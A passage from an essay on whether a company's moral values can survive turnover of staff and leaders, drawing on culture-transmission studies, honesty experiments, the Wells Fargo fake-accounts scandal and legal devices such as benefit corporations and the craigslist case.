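| Engineers who leave each year | Original engineers left after ten years | Careful engineers in the long run |
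|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | About 35 | About 95 |
| 30 of 100 | About 3 | About 88 |
| 60 of 100 | None | About 81 |

Even if more than half the engineers leave every year, about four in five of those at work will be careful. Without training or good examples, the share would fall to half, the same as among recruits. The company could prevent this by hiring only careful people. Zucker reports a study by Pamela Tolbert that found a similar trade-off in law firms. The more a firm recruited from the law school its senior lawyers had attended, the less it relied on formal reviews and training programmes.

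Training has limits as well. *Opinion transmission in organizations* describes a simulation of people who join an organisation, seek advice from colleagues and eventually leave. It builds on a theory that people influence each other only if their opinions are already similar enough. On that theory, the lift maker's engineers could persuade a recruit who is a little careless, but perhaps not one who thinks safety checks are a waste of money.

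My imaginary company also teaches the same lesson every year. Suppose 30 engineers leave annually, and a new chief executive tells the trainers to promote speed instead. If the trainers win over half of the careful engineers each year, the number of careful engineers falls from 88 to about 38 after one year and 21 after two. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how the process that protects a culture when staff leave can also destroy it quickly when leaders change what the company teaches. To assess the continuity objection, we therefore need to separate staff turnover from leadership turnover.

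### When two companies' habits meet

A merger brings in a group of newcomers who already share habits. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer created small laboratory companies to see what happens when such groups combine. Each company had a manager and an employee, who both had the same 16 photographs of offices. The researchers showed the manager eight of these in a particular order, and the manager had to describe them so that the employee could pick them out. The faster they finished, the more both earned.

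Over 20 rounds, each pair developed its own shorthand for the pictures. One pair first described a picture as two men and a woman looking at charts on computer screens, and ended up calling it "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". Pairs took an average of 249 seconds in the first round and 48 in the last.

Weber and Camerer then merged pairs of companies. A manager from one company now had to direct two employees, an old partner and someone from the other company. In the next round, the average time jumped to 130 seconds. Over the first five rounds after the merger it was 111 seconds, compared with 52 over the last five before it, and it rose in all 11 sessions. The old partners slowed down too, because they had to wait while the manager explained things to the newcomer. Groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra person probably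 didn't cause the slowdown.

The merged companies recovered quite quickly, averaging 61 seconds over the last five rounds. They also needed only three people to do work that had previously taken four. If we count this saving, they had overtaken the original companies by the sixth round.

Most participants did not foresee the difficulty. Before the merger, 33 of 43 predicted that their merged company would be faster on average than it was. Afterwards, they tended to blame one another. Employees from the acquired companies rated their old managers' ability at an average of 6.7 out of 9, but their new managers' at 4.8. Members of the acquiring companies acknowledged that the new employee had the harder job, but still rated that person as less competent.

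Engineers from the lift maker and the escalator maker could misunderstand each other in the same way. Suppose both companies' handbooks had the same rule against selling products with serious and likely faults. The lift maker's engineers call a fault likely if they expect it to appear in ordinary use, while the escalator maker's engineers mean that it will appear within a month. The two groups could then treat the same bracket differently. After the merger, each would be puzzled by the other's decisions, and the lift engineers might conclude that their new colleagues don't care about safety, when they only define "likely" differently.

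Weber and Camerer used a shared language to represent culture, though they acknowledge that real cultures also include values, norms and ways of doing things. Nobody in their experiment had to give up a moral conviction. Using a new word for a picture requires no sacrifice once everyone has learned it, so the quick recovery doesn't show that two companies with different values would come to agree as quickly. The experiment also didn't replace people gradually. Weber and Camerer suggest studying gradual replacement to find out whether a company's culture could remain intact after all the original employees had gone.

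When a group replaces its members gradually, newcomers overlap with existing members, so they can learn from several people and also influence them. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* contrasts experiments of this kind, like Jacobs and Campbell's, with transmission chains, in which each person learns only from the one before. Directors ordinarily join a board with this overlap, but a buyer who replaces the whole board at once removes it.

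### Do directors' own values affect their judgement?

Replacing a company's leaders changes its moral judgement only if the new leaders want something different. In *Shareholderism*, Adams, Licht and Sagiv (2009) examined how far directors' decisions depend on their personal values. They surveyed the directors and chief executives of all 288 publicly traded companies in Sweden and received answers from 502 board members and 126 chief executives or their deputies, about a third of those they approached.

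The respondents judged dilemmas based on real court cases, with the names removed. In one, a rich company wanted to use its surplus to benefit customers instead of shareholders. In another, a company that was closing down wanted to pay its workers more than the law required. In a third, a company refused to make a business change that would have raised profits but might have harmed the neighbourhood. None of the dilemmas allowed a compromise that would satisfy everyone.

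Adams and colleagues also measured the respondents' personal values with a standard psychological questionnaire. Respondents who gave high priority to power, achievement and independence sided with shareholders more often. Those who gave high priority to universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature, did so less often. Together, these four values accounted for 21% of the variation in the answers. How much respondents cared about pleasure made almost no difference.

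This is good evidence for the second step of the continuity objection, at least as a claim about individuals. If shareholders replaced three directors who cared about everyone's welfare with three who cared mainly about winning, the new directors would probably approach such dilemmas differently. But four-fifths of the variation had other sources. An earlier study of American chief executives, which Adams and colleagues cite, also found mostly no significant link between the executives' values and the groups they paid attention to.

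The direction of influence is also uncertain. Adams and colleagues surveyed sitting directors, some of whom may have learned to value competition by working in competitive companies. Directors of more profitable companies sided with shareholders more often. This might be because directors who favor shareholders make companies profitable, because profitable companies attract them, or because success changes what directors think. If a company shapes its directors' values, the correlation between values and decisions is partly evidence that its conduct persists when directors are replaced.

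Under Swedish law, employees' unions appoint some directors. In the dilemma about redundancy pay, these directors supported the workers, whereas most other directors and chief executives supported shareholders. But on average even the employee representatives favoured shareholders over customers and neighbours, though by a smaller margin than the others did. Adams and colleagues think that the role itself encourages directors to balance different interests. If so, even a very different successor may judge much as the previous director did. However, unions may choose people who already think this way.

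When asked which philosophy the company should publish on its website, all three groups preferred a statement that it served many interests to one that it existed for its shareholders. Yet the same people mostly sided with shareholders in the specific cases. A change of board might therefore change the company's decisions but not its published values, or the reverse.

The respondents also answered alone, about imaginary companies, and did not have to defend their answers to colleagues. On a real board, each would have one vote and would know about the company's past decisions. Real boards also may not discuss such differences openly. A 1989 study of American directors, quoted by Adams and colleagues, found that their discussions "often resemble a charade" because the directors conceal the standards they judge by. The survey shows what views directors might bring to a meeting, but not how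 the company acts afterwards.

### Does the company follow its chief executive?

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who had moved from one large American company to another. Suppose a company that usually borrows little borrows heavily under a certain chief executive, who then moves to a second company and does the same there. The manager's own style would be a natural explanation. Bertrand and Schoar estimated how much a manager's identity helped explain what a company did, after allowing for the company's usual behaviour and the conditions of each year.

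Knowing who the manager was helped significantly to explain many company decisions, including those about investment, borrowing and acquisitions. Managers with business degrees tended to be more aggressive, and those from older generations more cautious. On the face of it, this supports the objector, since part of what looks like a company's character seems to leave with the manager.

But companies don't choose their managers at random. If the lift maker's board has already decided to expand, it may hire a chief executive known for expanding companies. The company will then change after the new chief executive arrives, although the board had decided on the change beforehand. The same problem arises if the board hires a famously careful engineer after an accident.

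In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce tried to separate the chief executive's influence from the board's. They studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's performance or plans, such as death or ill health. If each leader imposes a personal style, company policies should change unusually sharply after these departures. The researchers found no unusual changes, but they did find unusually large ones after other departures, when the board may have replaced the chief executive to change direction.

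These results favour the view that a new chief executive carries out a change the board already wanted. Individual leaders may still matter, since the board might not be able to make the change without the right person. But a company whose leader dies seems likely to look for someone who will carry on in much the same way. This fits the fact that American companies fill most top vacancies from inside. The objector can reply that boards change too, so the study only traces the company's judgement to a different group of temporary leaders.

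Neither study is about moral values. Investment and borrowing appear in a company's accounts, so researchers can compare them across thousands of companies, but the accounts don't show whether the lift maker would withhold a lift with a cracked bracket. A more direct test would compare how companies handled safety complaints before and after a chief executive died unexpectedly. If companies kept handling complaints the same way under successors with different personal values, that would be evidence of a standing practice. To call it a moral value, we would still need to know whether they handled complaints well when doing so was expensive.

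In the 1990s and early 2000s, some American companies falsely dated executives' share options to an earlier day when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. In *Suspect CEOs, Unethical Culture, and Corporate Misbehavior* (2015), Lee Biggerstaff, David Cicero and Andy Puckett found that companies whose chief executives had benefited from this practice were also more likely to overstate their earnings. The link was strongest where the chief executive had been hired from outside the company, and misconduct increased after these executives arrived.

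The timing suggests that a dishonest leader can make a company less honest. This evidence is not conclusive, because a board whose standards were already slipping might be more willing to hire such a person. Fee and colleagues raised the same problem about managers' styles. But the result fits the calculation about the hundred engineers. An outsider who changes what a company teaches and tolerates may, within a few years, undo standards that survived decades of ordinary turnover.

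A leader can have this effect without committing fraud. In a 2015 study of financial reporting, Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith compared chief executives who owned luxury goods, such as expensive cars and boats, with those who did not. Those who did were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but other people in their companies were. During their time in charge, these companies were also more likely to weaken the board's oversight and to give executives stronger financial incentives to misreport. The study cannot prove that the chief executive caused these changes, since the board had to agree to many of them. But it suggests how the lift maker might become careless under a new chief executive who never speaks against safety but appoints a risk-taking finance director, ties bonuses to the number of lifts sold, and stops sending the engineers' reports to the board.

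## How do members' cultures and incentives add up to conduct that no one chose?

A chief executive who ties bonuses to the number of lifts sold can lead the company to sell a dangerous one without telling anyone to. Suppose a bracket has to hold 1,000 kilograms, and the lift maker's designers have always made it strong enough for 1,500. To save money, they reduce this to 1,300, relying on the purchasing department to buy good steel. The purchasing department switches to steel that is 15% weaker, relying on the designers' wide margin. Because the installers have never seen a bracket fail, they leave out an awkward bolt, which takes away another 10% of the strength. Any one or two of these changes would be safe, but with all three the bracket holds only about 995 kilograms.

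Nobody at the lift maker chose to sell brackets that are too weak. Much of what a company does may come from habits and rewards spread across its staff, whereas the continuity objection assumes that a company's judgement is whatever its leaders think. Changes of leadership would then matter less, but there would be a new doubt, because conduct that nobody chose doesn't look much like the expression of a moral value.

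### Group facts and individual facts

The weakness of the bracket is *emergent* in a modest sense, since it results from the three departments' decisions together and from none of them alone. Anyone who knew what each department had done could calculate the result. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*. A company's conduct supervenes on facts about individuals if it could not have been different without some difference in those people or their relations with each other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* mentions temperature as a similar case. The motion of all the molecules in a gas determines its temperature, though no single molecule has one.

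The relations between people matter as much as the people themselves. *Are There Really Social Causes?* observes that a thing's social properties typically depend on facts outside it. A number on a whiteboard is a sales target only because of who wrote it and what they can do to people who miss it. If a researcher studied each of the lift maker's salespeople separately, without asking who could dismiss whom, much of their behaviour would make no sense.

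Understanding Society's *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) explains that Pettit and the philosopher Frank Jackson separate two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether a person's beliefs and reasoning are fundamentally independent of the groups they belong to, which atomists believe and holists deny. The second, which divides individualists and collectivists, is whether social forces override people's own agency. So one can consistently believe that salespeople learn from each other how to think about a sale and that every sale is the work of some salesperson.

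The same group pattern can arise from different people or from the same people acting differently. The bracket would have been just as weak if the designers had trimmed more and the installers had kept the bolt, or if other people had held all the jobs. This is why a fact about the group can explain an outcome even though the group fact depends entirely on facts about individuals.

Jackson and Pettit set out the idea of a *program explanation* in several papers around 1990. When water boiling in a sealed flask cracks the glass, a particular molecule strikes the glass and breaks it. But the temperature also explains the crack, because at that temperature some molecule or other was almost bound to strike hard enough. In their terms, the temperature *programs for* the crack. A group-level fact programs for an outcome if the individual facts that made it true produced the outcome, and any other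 individual facts that could have made it true would have produced the outcome too. A program explanation cites such a group-level fact.

Suppose Anna, a salesperson, ships a lift with a cracked bracket because she will lose her job if she misses her target. If the company sets every salesperson a target that few can meet honestly, and dismisses those who miss it, that policy also explains why somebody would have shipped a faulty lift even if Anna had refused.

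A reductionist can reply with an argument that the philosopher Jaegwon Kim made about minds and brains. If Anna's fear and actions are enough to get the lift onto the lorry, there is nothing left for the company's policy to cause. The policy and Anna's actions are unlikely to each be a complete cause, because then every sale would be like a killing by two assassins who fire at the same moment, and such coincidences are rare.

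Jackson and Pettit accept much of this objection. They think a program property is relevant to explaining events, but not that it adds any causal influence of its own. A reductionist could also say, correctly in principle, that a full account of how each salesperson would respond to every threat and reward would contain the same information. But that account would have to describe the targets and the managers' powers, so it would still include the policy.

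Christian List and Peter Menzies proposed a stricter test, which requires a group-level fact to *make a difference* to the outcome. A fact makes a difference if the outcome follows when the fact is present and does not follow when it is absent. This test is useful because someone can check it. If faulty sales stop when the lift maker drops its targets but keeps the same salespeople, the targets made a difference.

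Bliss and Fernandez, in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that Jackson and Pettit's framework works for explanations based on *higher-level* properties but not for those based on *higher-order* ones. On the usual definitions, a higher-level property belongs to a whole because of its parts, as temperature belongs to a gas. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Being poisonous, for instance, is having some chemical make-up or other that causes illness. Pressure to sell looks like a higher-level property of the lift maker. But Björnsson and Hess define a company's attitudes by the role they play, and on that definition valuing safety looks like a higher-order property. If Bliss and Fernandez are right, program explanation may help least with values.

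Even a successful program explanation does not settle whether a company holds moral values. The temperature explains why the flask cracked, but the flask has no values. We need to know which mechanisms produce a company's conduct before we can judge whether any of them amounts to a value.

### Who joins and who stays

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* that an organisation's character comes mostly from the kinds of people in it. People apply to places they think will suit them, organisations hire selectively, and people who don't fit leave. Schneider called these steps attraction, selection and attrition; Harrison and Carroll's model also included the last two. Together they make members more alike over time, even if nobody plans it. In 1998 Schneider and three colleagues compared the personality tests of about 13,000 managers in 142 American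 organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation tended to resemble each other. But two companies full of outgoing, decisive managers could still differ completely in how much they care about safety.

Gill, Heinz and colleagues (2023) studied a trait much closer to honesty. They had business and economics students play a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters increase the amount, and the recipient decides how much to give back. They then followed the students' careers for more than six years. The 75 who went into finance had returned 14.8% on average, compared with 22.8% among the rest, according to BloombergQuint's *They Failed a Trust Test, Then Chose Finance. Any Questions?*. As senders, the two groups behaved much alike. Matthias Sutter, one of the researchers, inferred from this that the future financiers were not simply more selfish,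 since selfish people would also have sent less.

The students who wanted to work in finance were already less trustworthy, and employers did not correct for this when they hired. A bank could therefore end up with less trustworthy staff without teaching anyone to be dishonest or deciding to recruit such people. A new chief executive who spoke about trust would still hire from the same applicants.

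People may also bring norms from the places where they grew up. Jason DeBacker, Bradley Heim and Anh Tran studied this in 2015 with confidential audit data from the US tax authority. Companies whose owners came from countries with more corruption evaded more tax in the United States. The effect was strong in small companies and weaker in larger ones. When the government stepped up enforcement in the mid-2000s, tax evasion fell overall, but less among companies with owners from corrupt countries.

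The effect of size fits the idea that a small company behaves much as its owner does, while a large company's tax return also depends on its procedures and many other people. But large companies also have professional tax advisers and expect more audits, so the pattern doesn't prove that they have a culture of their own. The results are averages across countries and give no grounds for suspecting any particular owner. In 2016 Xiaoding Liu reported similar results for large American companies. Liu estimated each company's corruption norms from the family backgrounds of its senior insiders, and found that companies with high scores were more likely to commit accounting fraud and backdate share options. The evidence suggested that such companies both attracted people willing to bend the rules and influenced the people who worked there.

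Incentives can overwhelm norms of this kind. Until 2002, diplomats at the United Nations in New York could ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel found that diplomats from more corrupt countries had far more unpaid tickets. Then the city gained the power to take away their special number plates, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%. The new penalty probably caused the drop, since the diplomats' values presumably didn't change in a few weeks.

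### What the company rewards

In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) tested how shared rewards affect honesty. They put German participants in pairs. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the result. Player B saw A's reported number, then rolled another die in private and reported that result. If the reported numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so a pair of sixes earned each player €6. Otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair did this 20 times, and nobody could check the dice.

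Honest pairs would match in about one round in six. The researchers also varied how they paid B and asked some people to play both parts alone.

| How the players earned money | Matches reported in 20 rounds, on average |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 3.3 |
| Both earn the matching number | 16.3 |
| B earns €6 for any match | 15.3 |
| B earns €1 for any match | 12.2 |
| B earns €1 whether or not there is a match | 8.3 |
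| One person plays both parts | 11.0 |

People lied more in pairs than alone, even though their partner could see how suspicious the reports looked. They also lied when only their partner gained, which suggests that they acted out of loyalty as well as greed. When rewards were shared, half of the B players reported a match in every round.

Changing A's pay changed the number of matches by almost the same amount as changing B's pay, even though only B could turn A's number into a match. So we can't explain the lying by looking only at the incentives of B, who told the decisive lie. At the lift maker, an engineer might report a test result to a manager who signs the safety certificate. If both receive a bonus whenever a lift passes, changing the engineer's bonus could affect what the manager signs.

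The flat payment also cost the experimenters less. They paid €2.80 a round when B earned a flat €1, compared with €8.56 when the players shared the rewards. An honest B should have preferred the flat payment, since honest play with shared rewards earned only about €0.58 a round. Weisel and Shalvi suggest that an employer could learn something about applicants by offering them this choice.

A second experiment with 236 people in Britain gave similar results, and doubling the stakes made no difference. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) later combined experiments with 10,923 participants and did find more lying when the rewards were higher. It also found less lying in field studies than in laboratories, and less when the lies hurt a third party. Concern for passengers might therefore reduce lying at the lift maker, but a manager who signs certificates in an office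 may never think of them. In nearly all these tasks, participants ran no risk of punishment, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often colleagues lie together at work.

### What newcomers learn from colleagues

In one version of Weisel and Shalvi's first experiment, both players in a pair earned the number they reported if their reports matched. Five A players in this version reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only a third of the other B players did so. Under the other payment schemes, B players whose partners always reported a six were less likely to report a match every time. Across many experiments, Leib and colleagues also found that people lied more when their partners lied, and that lying increased as the task went on. Newcomers can apparently learn what a group tolerates without anyone explaining it.

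The best-known attempt to detect such a norm in a real industry is Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal's *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014). They recruited 128 employees of a large international bank and asked half of them seven questions about their work, such as what they did at the bank, and the other half about things like how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants received the money only if they did at least as well as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

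The questions were meant to separate the effect of banking culture from the effect of who becomes a banker. Bankers may differ from other people in many ways, but those prompted to think about their jobs were chosen at random. Cohn and colleagues found that thinking about work made bankers less honest, and the norms they associated with work were a likely reason. The study did not find this effect among employees in other industries or among students who answered questions about banking.

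*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in two other regions. The table shows the share of tosses that participants in both studies reported as wins. Honest reports would average 50%.

| | After questions about other things | After questions about work or banking |
|---|---|---|
| Bankers in the original study (128) | 51.6% | 58.2% |
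| Employees in other industries (133) | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| Students (222) | 57.9% | 56.4% |
| Bankers in the Asia Pacific (620) | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Bankers in the Middle East (148) | 54.9% | 56.9% |

The new groups of bankers cheated a little, but not significantly more when they had been thinking about work. In the original study, bankers who thought about work agreed more strongly that social status depends on financial success, and Cohn and colleagues saw this belief as a possible cause of the cheating. Rahwan and colleagues could not reproduce the stronger agreement either.

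In *Bankers are more honest than the rest of us*, the behavioural economist Jason Collins (2022) points to the second and third rows. The only honest group in the original study was the bankers who had been thinking about something other than work, so the same data could be reported as evidence that bankers are unusually honest off duty. Collins believes neither interpretation and thinks the differences are noise. Stöckl (2015), in *Dishonest or professional behavior?*, argues for another reading. As Collins describes it, the questions may have reminded bankers of their professional skill of taking calculated risks when only the higher score wins.

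The replication also has a serious weakness. Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). Banks with something to hide probably refused. Cohn and colleagues replied that commercial banks may also have a different culture from banks that trade and manage investments. But if so, their own finding applies to only a small part of the industry. They had already warned, in their summary for the University of Zurich, that the study could not show that banking in general has a dishonest culture.

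The coin tosses are weak evidence that a company's culture makes honest people dishonest. They are also weak evidence against it, since answering seven questions is very different from spending years among colleagues who cheat. Villeval (2014), in *Professional identity can increase dishonesty*, adds that influence probably runs both ways, since a bad culture may corrupt individuals and individuals' misconduct also changes what their colleagues regard as normal.

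Surveys of ordinary workplaces come closer to the conditions that matter. In *The suspension of morality in organisations*, Fida and colleagues (2024) studied *moral disengagement*, the habit of finding justifications that make misconduct seem acceptable. In four studies, one covering 3,050 workers in 113 organisations, the more people thought their organisation reasoned this way, the more likely they were to break rules for its benefit and to keep quiet about problems. Surveys like these can't easily show whether the belief or the misconduct came first, because people who have already broken the rules have a motive for saying that everyone at their company does the same.

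*Beyond "bad apples" and "crooked executives"*, an article from the business school ESMT Berlin, describes how a manager justified the bribery at the engineering company Siemens that came to light in 2007. "We did it for the company," he explained. He said he had wanted to save his business unit and thousands of jobs. Other people assume that anything the law does not forbid is beyond moral objection.

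In work that ESMT Berlin (2026) announced in October, Ulf Schaefer, Urs Müller and Johannes Habel describe how whole groups come to reason like this. In their three-phase theory, colleagues give one another justifications until a questionable practice seems acceptable. This happens before the major misconduct, whereas earlier research often studied the excuses people make afterwards. Influential employees who approve of the practice speed up the process, as does strong loyalty that discourages people from objecting. Throughout, the employees may still think of themselves as ethical.

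The researchers illustrate this with famous scandals at Volkswagen, Siemens, Wells Fargo and Purdue Pharma. The cases make the theory plausible but don't test it, because every company in the group had a scandal. To test whether the three phases predict misconduct, someone would have to look for them in many companies before anyone knew which would have a scandal.

### The accounts at Wells Fargo

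Branch staff at Wells Fargo, a large American bank, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined the bank $100 million. The bank estimated that employees might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for 565,000 credit cards without permission. A later review covering more years raised the estimate to about 3.5 million accounts. The bank's independent directors published an investigation in April 2017. In 2020 the bank paid $3 billion to settle with the US government and admitted to a detailed statement of facts.

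The branches belonged to the Community Bank division, whose leaders judged success largely by how many products it sold to each customer. The directors' report found that these leaders set sales goals they expected only about half of the regions to meet. Managers tracked sales constantly and ranked their staff, and people who fell behind feared for their jobs. One branch manager had a teenage daughter with 24 accounts and a husband with 21.

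Branch staff could also earn bonuses for selling more. But employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from their managers more often than the bonuses, so bonuses alone don't explain the cheating. The pressure varied by region and was especially heavy in parts of the south-west, including Los Angeles and Arizona, where some regional managers pushed their staff much harder than others did.

Staff turnover may have made the problem worse. At least 30% of the division's employees left each year, which didn't worry its leaders much because replacements were easy to find. Employees who hated selling people things they didn't need had a good reason to leave. The investigation didn't measure whether those who stayed were less scrupulous, but Schneider's theory would predict that they were.

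The way the bank divided its work hid the pattern, much as the lift maker's departments hid the weakness of the bracket. Investigators handled individual complaints, the personnel department handled individual dismissals, and the lawyers handled individual lawsuits. For years, nobody looked at the cases together to see what they had in common. The bank dismissed only about 1% of branch staff a year for sales misconduct, and senior managers took this as a reassuring sign that the other 99% were behaving well. In 2015, management told a board committee that the bank had dismissed 230 people. The directors learned the real number, about 5,300, when the bank settled with regulators the following year.

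No leader seems to have ordered staff to open false accounts, and the bank's rules forbade it. But according to the 2020 settlement, some senior leaders of the division knew about the problem as early as 2002, and internal investigators warned in 2004 and 2005 that it was getting out of hand. The leaders may not have wanted false accounts, but they played down the misconduct and chose to keep the targets that they had good reason to think were causing it.

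The case suits a program explanation well. Each false account had its own cause, in an employee who needed another sale that day. But the bank dismissed thousands of such employees and their replacements did the same thing, so the characters of those dismissed can't be the whole explanation. The directors' report found that misconduct rose as the goals became harder to meet and fell after the bank began to relax them. This is close to the test that List and Menzies propose, but the relaxed goals may not explain all of the fall. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practice in late 2013, at about the time misconduct peaked, and the bank also began to watch its staff more closely.

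### Stated and practised values

During all this, Wells Fargo was telling its staff to do what was right for customers, in a booklet called *The Vision & Values of Wells Fargo*. Most large American companies published similar statements. For a 2015 paper, *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales examined the websites of S&P 500 companies and found that 85% had a section on culture and about 70% listed integrity or respect among their values.

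The researchers found no connection between whether a company advertised a value and how well it performed. They then used a large survey that asked employees whether their managers' actions matched their words, and whether managers were honest and ethical in business. Companies that scored well on these questions tended to be more productive and profitable. It is hard to tell what causes this, because people who work for a thriving company may think better of its managers.

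In 2020, Donald Sull, Stefano Turconi and Charles Sull made a more direct comparison, between the official values of more than 500 large companies and over a million employee reviews on the website Glassdoor. Companies that officially valued integrity, for example, did not get better reviews for integrity than companies that never mentioned it. People who post reviews are not a random sample of employees, and some may judge a company more harshly because it advertises high standards. Still, if official values usually guided conduct, we would expect at least a modest correlation between those values and the reviews.

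Executives seem to know about the gap. John Graham, Jillian Grennan and two colleagues surveyed 1,348 executives in North America for a 2022 paper, and only 16% said their company's culture was where it should be. Their answers suggested that informal norms, such as whether employees feel able to raise a concern, matter as much as the stated values.

A statement of values can still be useful. An engineer at a lift maker who wants to stop a sale can point to the company's promise to put safety first, and a manager who overrules her then has something to explain. But this helps only if someone is willing to listen. Wells Fargo had the same values booklet for well over a decade while employees kept opening false accounts.

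### When a culture amounts to a value

Suppose the lift maker pays its engineers a bonus for every serious fault they report, and they report many. A new finance director then abolishes the bonus. If the reports stop, the habit was only a regularity that the bonus had produced, like the diplomats' sudden respect for parking rules. If the engineers keep reporting faults and criticise colleagues who don't, even when this harms their chances of promotion, they are treating danger to passengers as a reason in itself, and their culture includes a moral value.

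Like a joint commitment, this value may still belong to the engineers and not to the lift maker. If managers file away the engineers' reports and ship the lifts anyway, the company is ignoring a conscientious department. The value becomes the company's only if rules or customs of the kind Peter French described allow the reports to stop a sale.

A company's values and incentives can overlap. Most people will not keep doing something for decades if their employer punishes them for it, so a company that values safety has to reward safe work, or at least avoid penalising it. A board that cares about passengers might pay inspectors a flat salary for the reason suggested by Weisel and Shalvi's experiment. In that case, the incentive is part of how the company holds the value. To find out whether a company values safety, we should therefore ask why it has its incentives and what it does when it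 discovers that they endanger people.

While the lift maker's departments didn't know about each other's cost-cutting, the weak bracket was an accident of how the company divided its work. It may have shown carelessness, but not a judgement that passengers didn't matter. Then an engineer tested a finished bracket and reported that it held only 995 kilograms. If the company restores the missing strength and replaces the brackets it has already sold, it treats the danger as a reason to act, even though nobody chose to create it. If it reads the report and keeps selling the weak brackets, it has chosen to accept the danger.

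Wells Fargo's investigators delivered a report of this kind in 2004. Many of the staff who opened false accounts seem to have disliked doing it, and the practice declined when the sales pressure did, so it was a common behavior but hardly a shared value. The bank's professed concern for its customers hardly counts as a value either, because harm to customers was not enough to make its leaders abandon the sales goals. They did that only in the autumn of 2016, after regulators had fined the bank.

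## Can a company bind its future leaders to a value?

Wells Fargo told staff in a booklet to do what was right for customers, but the booklet could not stop the bank's leaders from putting sales first. Leaders who fear that their successors will do the same can try to prevent them from abandoning a value. Suppose the founders of the lift maker are about to retire and want to prevent later boards from selling a lift with a serious and likely fault. A board rule wouldn't be enough, because a new board could openly repeal it. The founders have five other options, which differ mainly in who can undo them.

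### Five kinds of lock

| Device | Who can undo it |
|---|---|
| A purpose clause in the company's charter | In Delaware, the board together with holders of a majority of the shares, or a larger share if the charter says so |
| Benefit corporation status | In Delaware, the same majority since 2020 (two-thirds before that) |
| Ownership by a foundation or trust | The trustees, within limits set by its founding deed, the courts and sometimes a regulator |
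| A special veto share | Whoever holds the share |
| A separate board for the social mission | Whoever can amend the contract or bylaws that created it |

The lift maker's founders could write into its charter, the document that creates the company, that it exists to carry passengers safely. This would restrain directors but not shareholders, who may be the ones pressing for bolder directors. It would also protect only the wording, because a court could not easily tell from the word "safely" how strong a bracket has to be.

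A benefit corporation is a business whose directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit. In Delaware, they must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter (Fenwick, *Delaware Court of Chancery Exempts PBC Directors from Revlon Duties*, 2026). But only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not an injured passenger, for example, and they generally need at least 2% of the shares.

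Under foundation ownership, a body with no owners of its own holds a controlling stake in the company. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, controls most of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. This shifts the problem of turnover to the foundation, whose trustees also change. In 2002 the trustees who controlled the chocolate maker Hershey on behalf of a school for poor children tried to sell the company. They dropped the plan after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court and the local community protested. Foundation ownership also does not guarantee a stable company board. In 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors all left after a disagreement with the foundation.

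A veto share carries few ordinary rights but can outvote all other shares on certain questions. Since 1984 a separate company has held such a share in the news agency Reuters to protect its principles of independence and freedom from bias. The rules also barred anyone from owning 15% or more of Reuters. When the Canadian publisher Thomson bought the agency in 2008, the company holding the share made an exception for the Thomson family. A veto therefore protects a value only as long as its holder is willing to use it.

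A buyer can also promise to leave a separate board in charge of a company's social mission, as Unilever did when it bought Ben & Jerry's.

### What craigslist's founder could not do

The website craigslist publishes classified advertisements, most of them free. In 2004 the online marketplace eBay bought 28.4% of the company. The founder, Craig Newmark, and the chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned the rest and cared little about maximising profit. In June 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as Chandler recounts in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010).

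Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures. They staggered the board's elections, so that eBay could no longer elect a director by itself. They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy their existing ones. They also adopted a *poison pill*, a plan that issues many cheap new shares if someone buys more than a set amount, making a takeover prohibitively expensive. They defended the pill as a way to protect craigslist's culture of public service from a future owner. According to *The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010), no Delaware court had previously considered whether protecting a culture, apart from any benefit to shareholders, could justify such a plan.

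The judge, William Chandler, decided it could not. Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* reports that he let the staggered board stand but cancelled the poison pill and the share issue. In his view, people who choose a for-profit company and sell part of it to an investor take on a duty to promote its value for shareholders. He also thought Newmark and Buckmaster's real concern was what would happen to craigslist after they died, and that this was a personal preference.

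Chandler set a narrow limit. The two men could not use their powers as directors to impose their values on craigslist's future at the expense of another shareholder. They could still run the company much as before, and he did not order it to charge for more advertisements.

Delaware created its version of the benefit corporation three years later. At first, a company needed the votes of 90% of its shares to convert, so a shareholder in eBay's position could have blocked the change. Since 2020 a simple majority has been enough. Under that rule, Newmark and Buckmaster could have converted craigslist without eBay's consent. When control of an ordinary company changes hands, its directors must usually seek the best price for shareholders. In 2026 a Delaware judge held that directors of a benefit corporation have no such duty, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization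 Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026).

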